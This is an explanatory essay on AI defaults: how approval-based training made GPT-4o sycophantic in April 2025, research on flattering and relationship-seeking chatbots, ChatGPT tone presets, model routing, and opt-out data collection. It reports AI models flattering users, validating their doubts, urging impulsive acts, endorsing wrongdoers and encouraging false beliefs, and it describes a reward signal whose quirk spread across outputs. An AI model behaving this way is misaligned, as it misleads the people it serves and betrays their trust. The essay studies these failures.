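Memory gives ChatGPT different information about each user, but everyone uses the same trained models. OpenAI also trains those models on people's reactions, and in April 2025 an update trained partly on users' approval made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and later that year gave users menus for choosing ChatGPT's tone.

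### How approval became part of the training

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's replies on criteria such as whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The training then makes high-scoring replies more likely.

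For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. These clicks are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour replies that agree with the user. The update included other changes, such as to memory and the freshness of the data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

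An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply to the grant writer's draft at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the frank reply scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. At 40%, the frank reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training makes flattery more likely.

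### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on its standard sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. But none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried it seemed to like it.

OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The A/B test of the April update therefore relied on much the same evidence as the update's new reward signal. If users' approval was a biased guide to what they wanted, the test shared that bias and was unlikely to reveal it.

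Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to check for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers. It released the update, which it now says was the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. User feedback had helped to cause this behaviour. By Sunday, early usage and further feedback had persuaded OpenAI that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

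OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later committed to testing for sycophancy before releases and to letting concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good.

### Pooled approval and personal profiles

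OpenAI combined the clicks of many users to train one model for all of them. The grant writer would have received more flattering comments in April 2025 even if she had never clicked either button. Her saved memories would have contained nothing to correct, and deleting all her chats would not have helped. If she had noticed the flattery, she might have offset some of it with a custom instruction asking for criticism.

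Averaging millions of clicks doesn't remove a bias that users share, and it hides the differences between them. If some people want praise and others want blunt criticism, a single model trained on their combined approval can't learn which kind of user it is talking to. A personal profile could record that difference, but it would keep any bias in the grant writer's own clicks.

An error is easier to notice when it affects every user at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and they all got the new version within two days. If ChatGPT had gradually learned to flatter only the grant writer, she and OpenAI might never have found out.

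### Rating the adviser who takes your side

Users may have got the agreeable assistant they wanted. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how such agreement affects people who ask for advice about a conflict. They first measured how often 11 language models sided with the user, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models' responses cleared the poster of fault in 51% of cases.

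In the first of two experiments, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read an AI reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the second, 800 people talked with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, or as the opposite. The table compares people whose AI agreed with them with those whose AI disagreed, all on scales of about seven points.

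| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Thought they were in the right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Intended to apologise or make amends | −1.45 points (28%) | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Would use the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People in both groups described the AI as objective or fair about equally often. A user may therefore rate flattery highly because she takes it for an honest assessment.

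The experiments had no neutral version for comparison. The critical AI in the second experiment treated people's conduct as morally unacceptable whatever they had done, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect annoyance at unfair criticism. Nobody had independently judged these real conflicts, and some people who came away feeling more in the right may have been correct. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so they don't know whether anyone later wished they had apologised.

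### Ratings after people act

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated, and found that conversations with the potential to distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions had higher approval than average. They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

Approval fell well below average when conversations showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements. Part of this drop comes from the method, because the researchers counted regret expressed in the conversation as one of the signs. But when users had adopted false beliefs, approval remained above average. In a separate sample of unrated conversations, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories with Claude's encouragement, and some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages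 as a result. Most still held the beliefs at the end of the conversation.

This limits how much a developer can learn by asking for ratings later. A delayed question can reveal that someone regrets sending a message, but not that they still hold a false belief. A person's endorsement is good evidence of what they would want on reflection only if they know the relevant facts.

Users had usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?" In its summary of the study, Anthropic says rates of sycophancy have declined from one generation of its models to the next. It adds that reducing sycophancy will not be enough, because people also hand over their judgement voluntarily.

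Sharma and colleagues then examined a preference model, a program that companies train to predict human ratings and use as a reward signal. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that take over a user's judgement or confirm a doubtful belief. Claude produced 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best from increasingly large groups of them. The share of these harmful replies among its picks did not change substantially as the groups grew. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour replies that were honest and harmless as well as helpful. It did not strongly favour the harmful replies, although the raw thumbs data might suggest it would, but it gave little protection against them.

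### Liking an assistant and wanting it

A longer trial distinguished how much people enjoyed an AI from how much they wanted to keep using it. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the chatbot's internal activations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", on a scale from −1 to +1. At the high end it was warm and humorous, talked about itself and tried to build a bond, while at the low end it was cold and formal. This warmth differs from sycophancy, but it can also earn high ratings in a short test.

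After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and liked the relationship-avoiding ones more than they had at first. They found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout. A company that trained its models on first impressions would overestimate how much people would keep enjoying a relationship-seeking assistant.

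The researchers measured wanting mainly by how sad people felt when conversations ended. Sadness was six points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it rose over the four weeks while people's enjoyment fell. People who had used these versions were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in future, but after a month their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had used the cold versions.

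Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want their AI more but like it less, and another 45% came to both want and like it more. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person came to want the AI more but like it less. The estimate was one in every 11 when people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics.

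Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to an ending. The trial also didn't measure whether people wished they wanted the AI less. But it gives developers a reason to distrust return visits as a sign of value, since some people keep coming back to an assistant they enjoy less and less.

### Memory and long conversations

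An assistant that remembers a user has more details to use in flattering them. OpenAI says that memory has sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general. It gives no figures for either statement.

Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. Participants rated its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for a chatbot that couldn't. But memory had no significant effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found the chatbot, and only slightly increased how much they saw it as a friend. The trial measured people's reactions, so it can't show whether memory made the chatbot agree with them more often.

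The best evidence on long conversations comes from Sharma and colleagues. When a conversation had a serious potential to distort someone's beliefs, the problem usually got worse as it went on. The user made a claim, Claude confirmed it, and the user then made a bolder one. In conversations where people asked for moral verdicts or decisions, the level of the problem mostly stayed steady. Since the users' claims also became more extreme, the pattern doesn't show how much the long history itself affected the model. Researchers could test that by asking a model the same question with and without the history and counting how often it agrees with the user.

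### The presets and tone controls

When OpenAI withdrew the April update, it said that a single default could not suit everyone and promised a choice of personalities. It added the first presets later in 2025 and, according to its November model announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), expanded the menu to eight: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reports that in December OpenAI added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which users can set to more, less or default. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a reviewer found that the settings had an immediate effect and could make ChatGPT sound like someone from human resources or an "overly-dramatic friend".

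Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, wrote in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all* that some people want neutral, direct replies, others want empathy, and most want both at different times. OpenAI's research had found that many users prefer a simple, guided choice to a long list of settings, so the company offered a short menu, with custom instructions for people who want finer control.

Simo also acknowledged that what people say they want in the moment may differ from what they want from AI over time. She wrote that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might consider making him always agree with her, though this would clearly be a bad idea. She said that where to draw the line is one of the central questions in designing these options.

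Simo's account also points to a weakness in presets. She says people want one assistant that adapts its tone to the situation, with more empathy about health and more directness about copywriting, but a preset applies to every chat until the user changes it. The grant writer might want Candid for her budget and Friendly for a conversation about her mother's illness. ChatGPT can still vary its tone within a preset, and users can ask for a different tone in a given chat. GPT-5.1 can also offer to update the settings after such a request, much as the newest Nest thermostat suggests changes to its schedule. Both risk turning a temporary wish into a lasting rule.

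### Tone and agreement

An assistant set to be less warm can still tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, choosing less warmth makes replies more emotionally neutral, and less enthusiasm makes them calmer. None of the four controls sets how readily ChatGPT agrees with the user.

In their experiment with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied both whether the AI agreed with people and whether it sounded like a close friend or a machine. The AI's agreement changed how right people thought they were, while the friendly style had some effect on how they saw the AI but didn't change how right they thought they were.

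Candid is the preset closest to what the grant writer needs. According to OpenAI's help page on personalities, it gives honest feedback and points out risks and gaps. The page includes sample replies to a user who asks whether they are overthinking an unanswered message. Efficient is clinical, Friendly is sympathetic and Candid is brisk, but all the presets reach much the same conclusion, that an hour's silence means very little. That is reasonable when they all start from a sound answer. But a user who picks Candid to avoid flattery needs ChatGPT to disagree with her more often when she is wrong, and the page gives no test results showing whether it does.

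Saved memories may also override a preset if they conflict with it, according to the help page. If ChatGPT had saved a memory that the grant writer prefers encouragement, that memory could soften the criticism she had explicitly asked for.

### Choosing flattery at setup

Users can also choose flattery themselves. Someone could pick Friendly, turn up the warmth and write "always support my decisions" in the custom instructions. She would have stated her preference clearly, but it could be as far from what she would want on reflection as her thumbs-up clicks are.

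Trying the tones first may not help much. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the advantage of the relationship-seeking versions was nearly three times as large in the first conversation as in the twentieth, so a user who samples tones on her first day is choosing when warmth is most appealing. She may also fail to recognise flattery, since people whose AI had sided with them still described it as objective.

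Choosing an agreeable assistant is not necessarily a mistake, and a person could do so after careful thought. One reader replied to Simo's essay, "I look for consistency in my tools, pushback in humans", and added that pushback from a model can become paternalism when they are trying to get something done.

The settings do have an important advantage over pooled approval, because one person can choose an agreeable assistant without imposing it on everyone else. The user can also see what she chose and reverse it. Her choice would be better informed if she compared sample comments without knowing which setting produced them, as suggested earlier for written profiles.

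### How many people choose, and what the rest get

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses before the company retired it in March 2026. If the other six alternatives to Default had each been equally popular, the seven together would have accounted for 17.5%, but Friendly or Professional may have been much more popular than Nerdy. The figure also counts responses, so a few heavy users could account for many of them.

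OpenAI published the number while explaining why its models had begun mentioning goblins so often. To train the Nerdy style, it had used a reward signal that unintentionally gave high scores to metaphors about creatures. Nerdy responses contained two-thirds of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many per response as other responses. But during training, mentions also rose by almost the same proportion in responses written without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because it reused some of the model's own replies as training examples.

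Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a reward meant for a warm preset could spread in the same way and make the default more flattering. The preset could then affect people who never open the settings menu, even if few people choose it.

ChatGPT's default tone has changed several times. GPT-5.1 made it warmer in November 2025. In May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, a new default model used fewer gratuitous emoji and asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions. It also drew more on past chats, files and connected email accounts, at first only for some paying users. The help page now describes the Default personality as "clear and neutral", although its sample reply about the unanswered message begins by reassuring the user that worrying is normal.

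## Which model answers by default: ChatGPT's automatic routing, 2025

OpenAI chooses both the tone of the reply and the model that writes it for people who never open a menu. ChatGPT offers fast models, which start answering at once, and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step and can take minutes. Reasoning models usually do better on hard questions but cost OpenAI more to run. Users could pick a model from a menu, but according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, most don't know there are different models, and those who do often can't tell which one suits their question.

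### A router in place of a menu

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router. By default, this software inferred from each question how much thought the answer needed and sent the question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. Shortly after the launch, Altman reported that the share of free users who used reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, the share had risen from 7% to 24%.

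Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users were angry. OpenAI soon let people choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes and brought back GPT-4o. Altman predicted that "most users will want Auto" (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). The backlash is a poor measure of how much people disliked routing, because users also complained that GPT-5 had less personality than the model it replaced.

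In September, OpenAI let paying users set how long the reasoning model thinks. It also changed the default for Plus users from the level now called Extended to the quicker Standard level, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. OpenAI said some people had found the answers slow.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheaper plan. From then on, GPT-5.2 Instant answered all their questions unless they selected Thinking from a menu in the message box. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

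### Four explanations

OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it made the December change "to maximize choice". But free users could already select Thinking by hand, so the change only removed their option of letting ChatGPT decide.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* focuses on cost. Every question the router sent to a reasoning model cost OpenAI more, and Gizmodo suspects the company expected many free users not to notice which model they were getting. The Decoder reports a third explanation from WIRED, whose source said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because people disliked waiting. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, according to user feedback. It said it might bring routing back for free users when the technology improved.

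These explanations are compatible. If people dislike waiting, some will leave, and a company has little reason to pay extra for slow answers that drive them away.

Altman's figures can't show which explanation mattered most, because they have no control group. GPT-5 brought new models and a new menu at the same time as the router, and curiosity about the launch may also have led people to try reasoning. Even if the router caused the whole increase, the figures measure how often it chose a reasoning model, not whether users wanted one. The starting figure of under 1% of free users choosing reasoning by hand is also ambiguous, since it could mean that few people wanted reasoning or that few had found the option.

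The reported fall in daily users has the same problem. WIRED's source gave a cause, but The Decoder's account includes neither the size of the fall nor a comparison with similar people who didn't have the router. OpenAI could have tested the effect of waiting by randomly giving some people the router, others fast answers, and a third group fast answers with an added delay. If the third group left as often as the first, the wait would be the likely cause. No experiment on users could show how much cost influenced the decision, because cost was OpenAI's concern.

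Daily use would also be a biased guide to what people want on reflection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fast answer is right 80% of the time, a reasoned one is right 95% of the time, and reasoning takes two minutes longer. The wait is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 13 minutes (2/0.15) of the user's time. The grant writer should therefore take the fast answer when she asks for a synonym, but wait for the reasoned one when she asks whether the funder's rules let her include office rent in her budget, because a mistake there could waste a day. But she notices the wait immediately and may never learn that it prevented a mistake, so a company that tracks whether she returns the next day will mostly measure her impatience.

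The router also couldn't account for the stakes unless her question revealed them. Unlike a menu, though, it could help people who would never think to change a setting. OpenAI had used it to send conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October 2025, OpenAI said GPT-5 Instant now handled these conversations equally well, and began sending them to that model instead.

### From routing to manual control

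OpenAI kept adjusting the defaults in 2026. On 10 January it shortened Standard thinking because, it said, "we observed users prefer faster responses". It also shortened Extended by mistake and did not restore it until 4 February. For 25 days, people who had explicitly chosen longer thinking got less of it, even though Extended was still selected.

In March, OpenAI moved automatic switching into a configuration menu. It was on by default, according to TechRadar. On 14 September, OpenAI ended automatic switching for complex questions on Plus and Pro as well.

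By early December 2026, most people had to request extra reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page, describes the following arrangement:

- Free and Go users get a model called Luna and can press a Think button for harder questions. The page gives the version as GPT-5.6 Luna, though the release notes for October say GPT-6 Luna.
- Plus and Pro users choose a thinking level with a slider.
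- Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT think for longer automatically.

According to an October version of OpenAI's help page, asking ChatGPT to "think harder" will not switch a Plus or Pro user to a higher level, so the user has to use the control. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety.

OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), which announced the Think button, shows it beside a box headed "Get smarter answers". The box lets users turn on deeper reasoning or upgrade to Plus. The button for free users therefore also advertises a subscription, which gives OpenAI a financial interest in where it puts the button and what the button does.

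But people who never press the button also benefit when the default model improves. On OpenAI's internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, replies with at least one factual error were 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, the earlier default, and 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model for paying users.

### Why people stay with a default

Psychologists usually explain default effects by three mechanisms, of which effort is the simplest. In December 2025, free users had to open a menu to turn on reasoning. The software users Mackay studied mentioned lack of time more often than any other barrier to customising.

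A default can also imply a recommendation, because people may assume the company chose it because it suits most users. Altman's remark about Auto made that recommendation explicit. The assumption is reasonable if the company knows more than the user and wants the same thing, but less so when the default also saves the company money, especially if the user doesn't know that.

Finally, people judge the alternatives against the default. They tend to feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, so someone used to instant replies may experience a two-minute wait as a loss that a better answer only partly makes up for. Someone used to Extended thinking may instead notice the loss of depth when Standard replaces it.

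The remedy depends on why people stay on Instant. If switching takes too much effort, a button beside the message box should help. If they take the default as advice, OpenAI could explain why it chose Instant. If Instant is the reference point against which they judge the alternative, that is harder to change, because they may have to use the alternative for a while before they can judge it fairly.

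### How large default effects are

*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Making an option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations. On a common conversion, if 50% of people would choose an option when it is not the default, about 77% would end up with it when it is. The effects varied widely; several studies found no significant effect, and in two the default made people less likely to take the option. Effects were larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when the default worked as a recommendation or reference point.

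Such averages may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented. They found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, along with signs of publication bias. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a statistical correction for that bias, and the average fell to 0.04, which was not clearly different from zero. By the earlier conversion, an effect of that size would raise uptake from 50% to only 52%.

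That result covers many kinds of nudge, including reminders and simpler information. For changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the corrected evidence was inconclusive. The true average effect of defaults could therefore be well below 0.68, but some defaults, such as automatic enrolment in retirement plans and Meta's hidden like counts, clearly had large effects. A company's own randomised test would be a better guide for a particular product than either average.

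### Google, Bing and the value of trying something

Regulators often respond to a company's self-interested default by requiring users to choose for themselves. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested this remedy with Google, which pays to be the default search engine on many devices. They recruited 2,354 American desktop users in the spring of 2024 and recorded their searches with a browser extension for two months. Their main results come from the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and stayed to the end.

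The researchers randomly assigned Google users to a control group or one of three treatments:

- **Active choice:** People had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got help setting it.
- **Temporary switch, then a choice:** People could earn money, in most cases $10, by using Bing for two weeks. They then made an active choice.
- **Changed default:** People could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days. Nobody reminded them to change it back.

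Only 1.2% of the active-choice group switched to Bing. But among people who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they then had to choose with no payment at stake. Of those who kept it and answered a later survey, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it.

The 33% figure excludes people who refused the offer, and they probably liked Google more. Since 58% accepted, about 19% of the whole group chose Bing after trying it. That is still about 16 times the share in the active-choice group, and the main difference between the groups was experience with Bing. Asking people to choose had little effect when they had used only one of the options.

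Inattention helped keep people on the changed default. Of the people offered the money, 81% accepted, and 46% of those were still using Bing two months later, or about 37% of the whole group. Asked why they had kept Bing, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. A company that saw only their searches could not have told these two groups apart, because both kept using Bing.

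Allcott and colleagues combine these influences in a model. Slightly simplified, the share of people who leave their default is

s = (1 − φ) · S(q − c)

Here φ is the share of people who never reconsider their default, q is how much better people believe the alternative is, and c is the effort of switching. S(q − c) is the share of attentive people, those who do reconsider, who would switch given their differing tastes. The researchers estimate that φ is 34% and c is close to zero. If 20% of attentive people preferred the alternative, only 0.66 × 20%, or about 13%, of all people would use it.

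An active choice removes φ and c but doesn't change q, so it has little effect on people who wrongly believe the alternative is worse. But it helps people who know both options. 14% of Bing users switched to Google when they had to choose.

The researchers then used the model to simulate several policies.

| Simulated change | Bing's market share | Consumer surplus per person per year |
|---|---|---|
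| Remove inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs | +13 points | +$6 |
| Show a choice screen when people install Chrome | +1.3 points | Small gain |
| Make Bing the default on all browsers | +39 points | −$73 |
| Make Bing the default, then show a choice screen later | +15 points | Almost no change |

Making Bing the default for everyone does a lot of harm because many people strongly prefer Google and some would never switch back. A delayed choice screen avoids most of that harm by letting people try Bing and then asking them to decide.

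These results come from desktop users who take online surveys, and they may not apply to phones. Search engines are also easier to compare than thinking levels, since people can run the same search on both in a few seconds. Still, the Think button requires less of users than an active choice does, because anyone who ignores it stays with the fast answer. The router had given free users access to reasoning for four months without their having to find a menu. Once they had seen both kinds of answer, OpenAI could have asked them to choose between Auto and Instant, but it made Instant the default instead.

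Another part of the experiment bears on Gizmodo's suspicion that free users would not notice a cheaper model. The browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page for some people who were being paid to use Bing. They rated Bing's quality lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall was not statistically significant, though the real one could have been as large as nine points. The result suggests that people may recognise a worse product and keep using it, so steady use is weak evidence that a cheaper default serves them well.

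### Paying for a better recommender

In Schleef's experiment, people tried both options before choosing between them, and many still judged them poorly. He first measured how 284 Americans felt about risk. In each later round, they picked from a ranked list of ten lotteries that could pay $0, $5 or $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by their value to that person. The other, the platform algorithm, subtracted the cost of paying the prize from that value. If a cautious person liked two lotteries equally, one paying $5 on average and a safer one paying $4, the platform algorithm ranked the safer one higher because it cost a dollar less.

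People used each algorithm for ten rounds. They could tell which one had produced each list by its colour and number, but they didn't know what either was designed to do. On average, they chose lotteries worth $0.57 less to them with the platform algorithm than with the one that served them. They also seemed to notice a difference, because they picked the top lottery 45% of the time with the algorithm that served them and 21% with the platform algorithm.

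Schleef then gave them $1 and let them pay for a better chance of getting the algorithm they preferred in the last ten rounds. The chance started at 50%, and each extra percentage point cost two cents. On average they paid 14 cents, enough to raise the chance by seven points. But three factors together explained only about 3% of the variation in what they paid: how much each person had gained from the better algorithm, how much time it had saved them, and which algorithm they had seen first.

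An important weakness of the test is that nobody stood to gain financially by paying. Certainty of getting the better algorithm cost $1 and raised the chance of getting it by only 50 percentage points, so paying made sense only if that algorithm was worth more than $2 extra, which it never was. The results show that 20 rounds of experience were not enough for people to put a sensible price on a modest benefit, but they don't show whether people would recognise a large benefit, or one that somebody had explained to them. Someone deciding whether Plus is worth $20 a month for better answers has a harder task, since she rarely finds out how good each answer was.

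### Letting people switch algorithms

*Letting Users Choose Recommender Algorithms* (Ekstrand and colleagues, 2015) examines a new version of the film site MovieLens that let users change the algorithm behind their recommendations whenever they liked. About 25% used the control. Most of these tried a few algorithms and then settled on one.

More people chose matrix factorisation than any other algorithm. It describes each film and user by hidden traits that it learns from ratings. Almost as many chose item-item filtering, which recommends films similar to those a person has rated highly. Far fewer chose a list of the films with the best average ratings, which was the same for everyone. The algorithms produced measurably different lists, but those differences did not directly predict which algorithm a person would choose.

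A quarter is high compared with the few per cent of people who use ranking controls on social media. MovieLens attracts people who enjoy rating films, and the control was part of a new version of the site, so ChatGPT's users would probably switch less. The study also tracked what people chose, not whether they later found better films. But those who switched could compare lists of real recommendations before settling, and they could judge each list partly by the films they already knew.

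ChatGPT's menu for regenerating a reply with a different model, which OpenAI simplified in March 2026, could serve the same purpose. The grant writer can ask about office rent, get the fast answer, and then rerun the question with more thinking. If she does this with ten questions whose answers she can check against the funder's rules, she will have better evidence for choosing a thinking level than OpenAI can get from whether she comes back the next day.

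## Preset choices about data and feeds: Anthropic, Meta and a Dutch court

Answering free users with a fast model saves OpenAI money. Other defaults let a company use people's data. If a user leaves a training switch on, the company can train its models on her conversations. If she leaves advertising settings alone, it may be able to choose adverts for her based on what she has told an assistant. In both cases the company benefits from her doing nothing, whether or not she would have agreed if asked.

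### Anthropic's pop-up

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train future Claude models on the chats and coding sessions of people with personal accounts unless they opted out. According to Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, it had not previously used consumer chats for training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes the old policy as allowing training only if users had turned it on. By either account, Anthropic had not trained on the data of people who did nothing.

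Existing users saw a pop-up about the new terms. According to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, the pop-up had a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch labelled "Help improve Claude", which was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without touching the switch agreed to both the terms and the training. Clicking "Not now" postponed the decision, at first until 28 September.

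Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October. After that date, people had to choose a training setting before they could continue using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). New users choose when they sign up. The change covers only new or resumed chats, and Anthropic does not use deleted conversations for future training. It keeps the chats of people who agree for up to five years, compared with 30 days for everyone else. Users can change the setting at any time, but they can't withdraw data that Anthropic has already used.

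Anthropic said the data would make Claude better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It also expected its systems for detecting harmful content to become more accurate and flag fewer harmless conversations.

### A question with the answer filled in

Anthropic's pop-up required everyone to respond, so the argument companies often use to defend defaults, that few people answer questions, is weak here. Anyone who responded without reading the pop-up carefully agreed to training. Anthropic could have offered two equally prominent buttons, one for each answer, with little extra effort for users. The firm that made new employees decide about their retirement plan did something similar.

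The design also combined the decision to accept new terms with the decision to share chats. A user has to accept new terms to keep using a service, so she may click "Accept" out of habit, but she can refuse to share her chats without losing access to Claude.

An opt-out rate would not show how many people had agreed on purpose, just as the acceptance rate for phone permissions didn't show how many recommendations fitted. If 70% of users share their chats and 30% opt out, it could be that everybody read the pop-up and 70% agreed, that 40% missed the switch and half of the rest agreed, or that 60% missed it and a quarter of the rest agreed.

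Anthropic could distinguish these cases by showing a random group the same pop-up with the switch off. Only people who noticed the switch and wanted it on would then share their chats. In the first case that would be 30%, and the 40-point difference between the two versions would equal the share who missed the switch. This assumes that the position of the switch doesn't change how attentive people are or what they want.

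### Personal and business accounts

OpenAI also trains on data from personal accounts by default, through a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", according to *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, a site critical of AI companies. OpenAI's help page on memory states that while the setting is on, the company may use both chats and what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Users can opt out either by turning the setting off in the app or by filing a request in OpenAI's privacy portal.

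Even if the grant writer has opted out, OpenAI may use a whole conversation for training if she clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a reply. She could easily miss this exception and let OpenAI train on her entire draft when she meant only to comment on one paragraph.

Business customers get the opposite default. OpenAI does not train on content from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic also exempted its work, government and education plans, and developers who pay to build on its models.

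If the grant writer pastes a confidential budget into her own account, OpenAI may train on it unless she has opted out, but by default it won't if she uses her charity's Business account. The sensitivity of the text can't explain the difference, because the budget is the same. Payment alone can't explain it either, because Anthropic's change covered its paying Pro and Max subscribers.

Bargaining power is a plausible explanation. A large organisation has lawyers and can take hundreds of subscriptions elsewhere, while an individual can cancel only one. But companies also owe confidentiality to clients and employees, and most would probably refuse to share their data if asked, so the protective default may match what they want. Even small firms get this default without negotiating, perhaps because larger customers insisted on it.

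OpenAI could separate these explanations more easily by asking a random sample of individuals the same question with no answer preselected. If most of them also refused, a difference in preferences could not justify the difference in defaults.

OpenAI does not always preset data settings in its own favour. In its web browser, Atlas, a separate switch for training on the pages people visit is off by default, according to OpenAI's help page.

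### The case for collecting data by default

The best argument for using chats for training by default is that everyone shares the benefit. One person's chats make almost no difference to a model, so she loses almost nothing by opting out, but if everyone opted out, the model might improve more slowly for all of them. MovieLens had a similar problem when the site learned little about the rest of its catalogue from the sign-up questions that were best for a newcomer. Relying on people who open a settings page could also skew the sample towards enthusiasts and away from occasional users.

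CERRE's *Harmful Online Choice Architecture*, a 2024 report from a European think tank, adds that every digital interface frames people's choices in some way. A company has to arrange its buttons somehow, for instance. The report also says that many such designs are helpful.

The case against a switch that starts on is that a user who would have refused can't take back what the company has already used. If the switch starts off, a user who would have agreed can turn it on later, and the company has lost some data. Suppose 70% of inattentive users would agree on reflection, and count the loss from each wrongly excluded user as 1. Starting with the switch on is better overall only if the harm to each wrongly included user is less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The harm is probably below that for a chat about spelling, but it could be well above it for a chat about an illness.

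The company also chooses the default before anyone knows these numbers, and has a reason to assume that the harm is small.

### Advertising in Meta AI and ChatGPT

Meta left users less choice about advertising. From 16 December 2025, it planned to use people's conversations with its AI chatbot to personalise the adverts they saw on Facebook and Instagram. Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo that users could not opt out (*Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*, 2025). This was a condition of using the chatbot rather than a default, since users had no other option.

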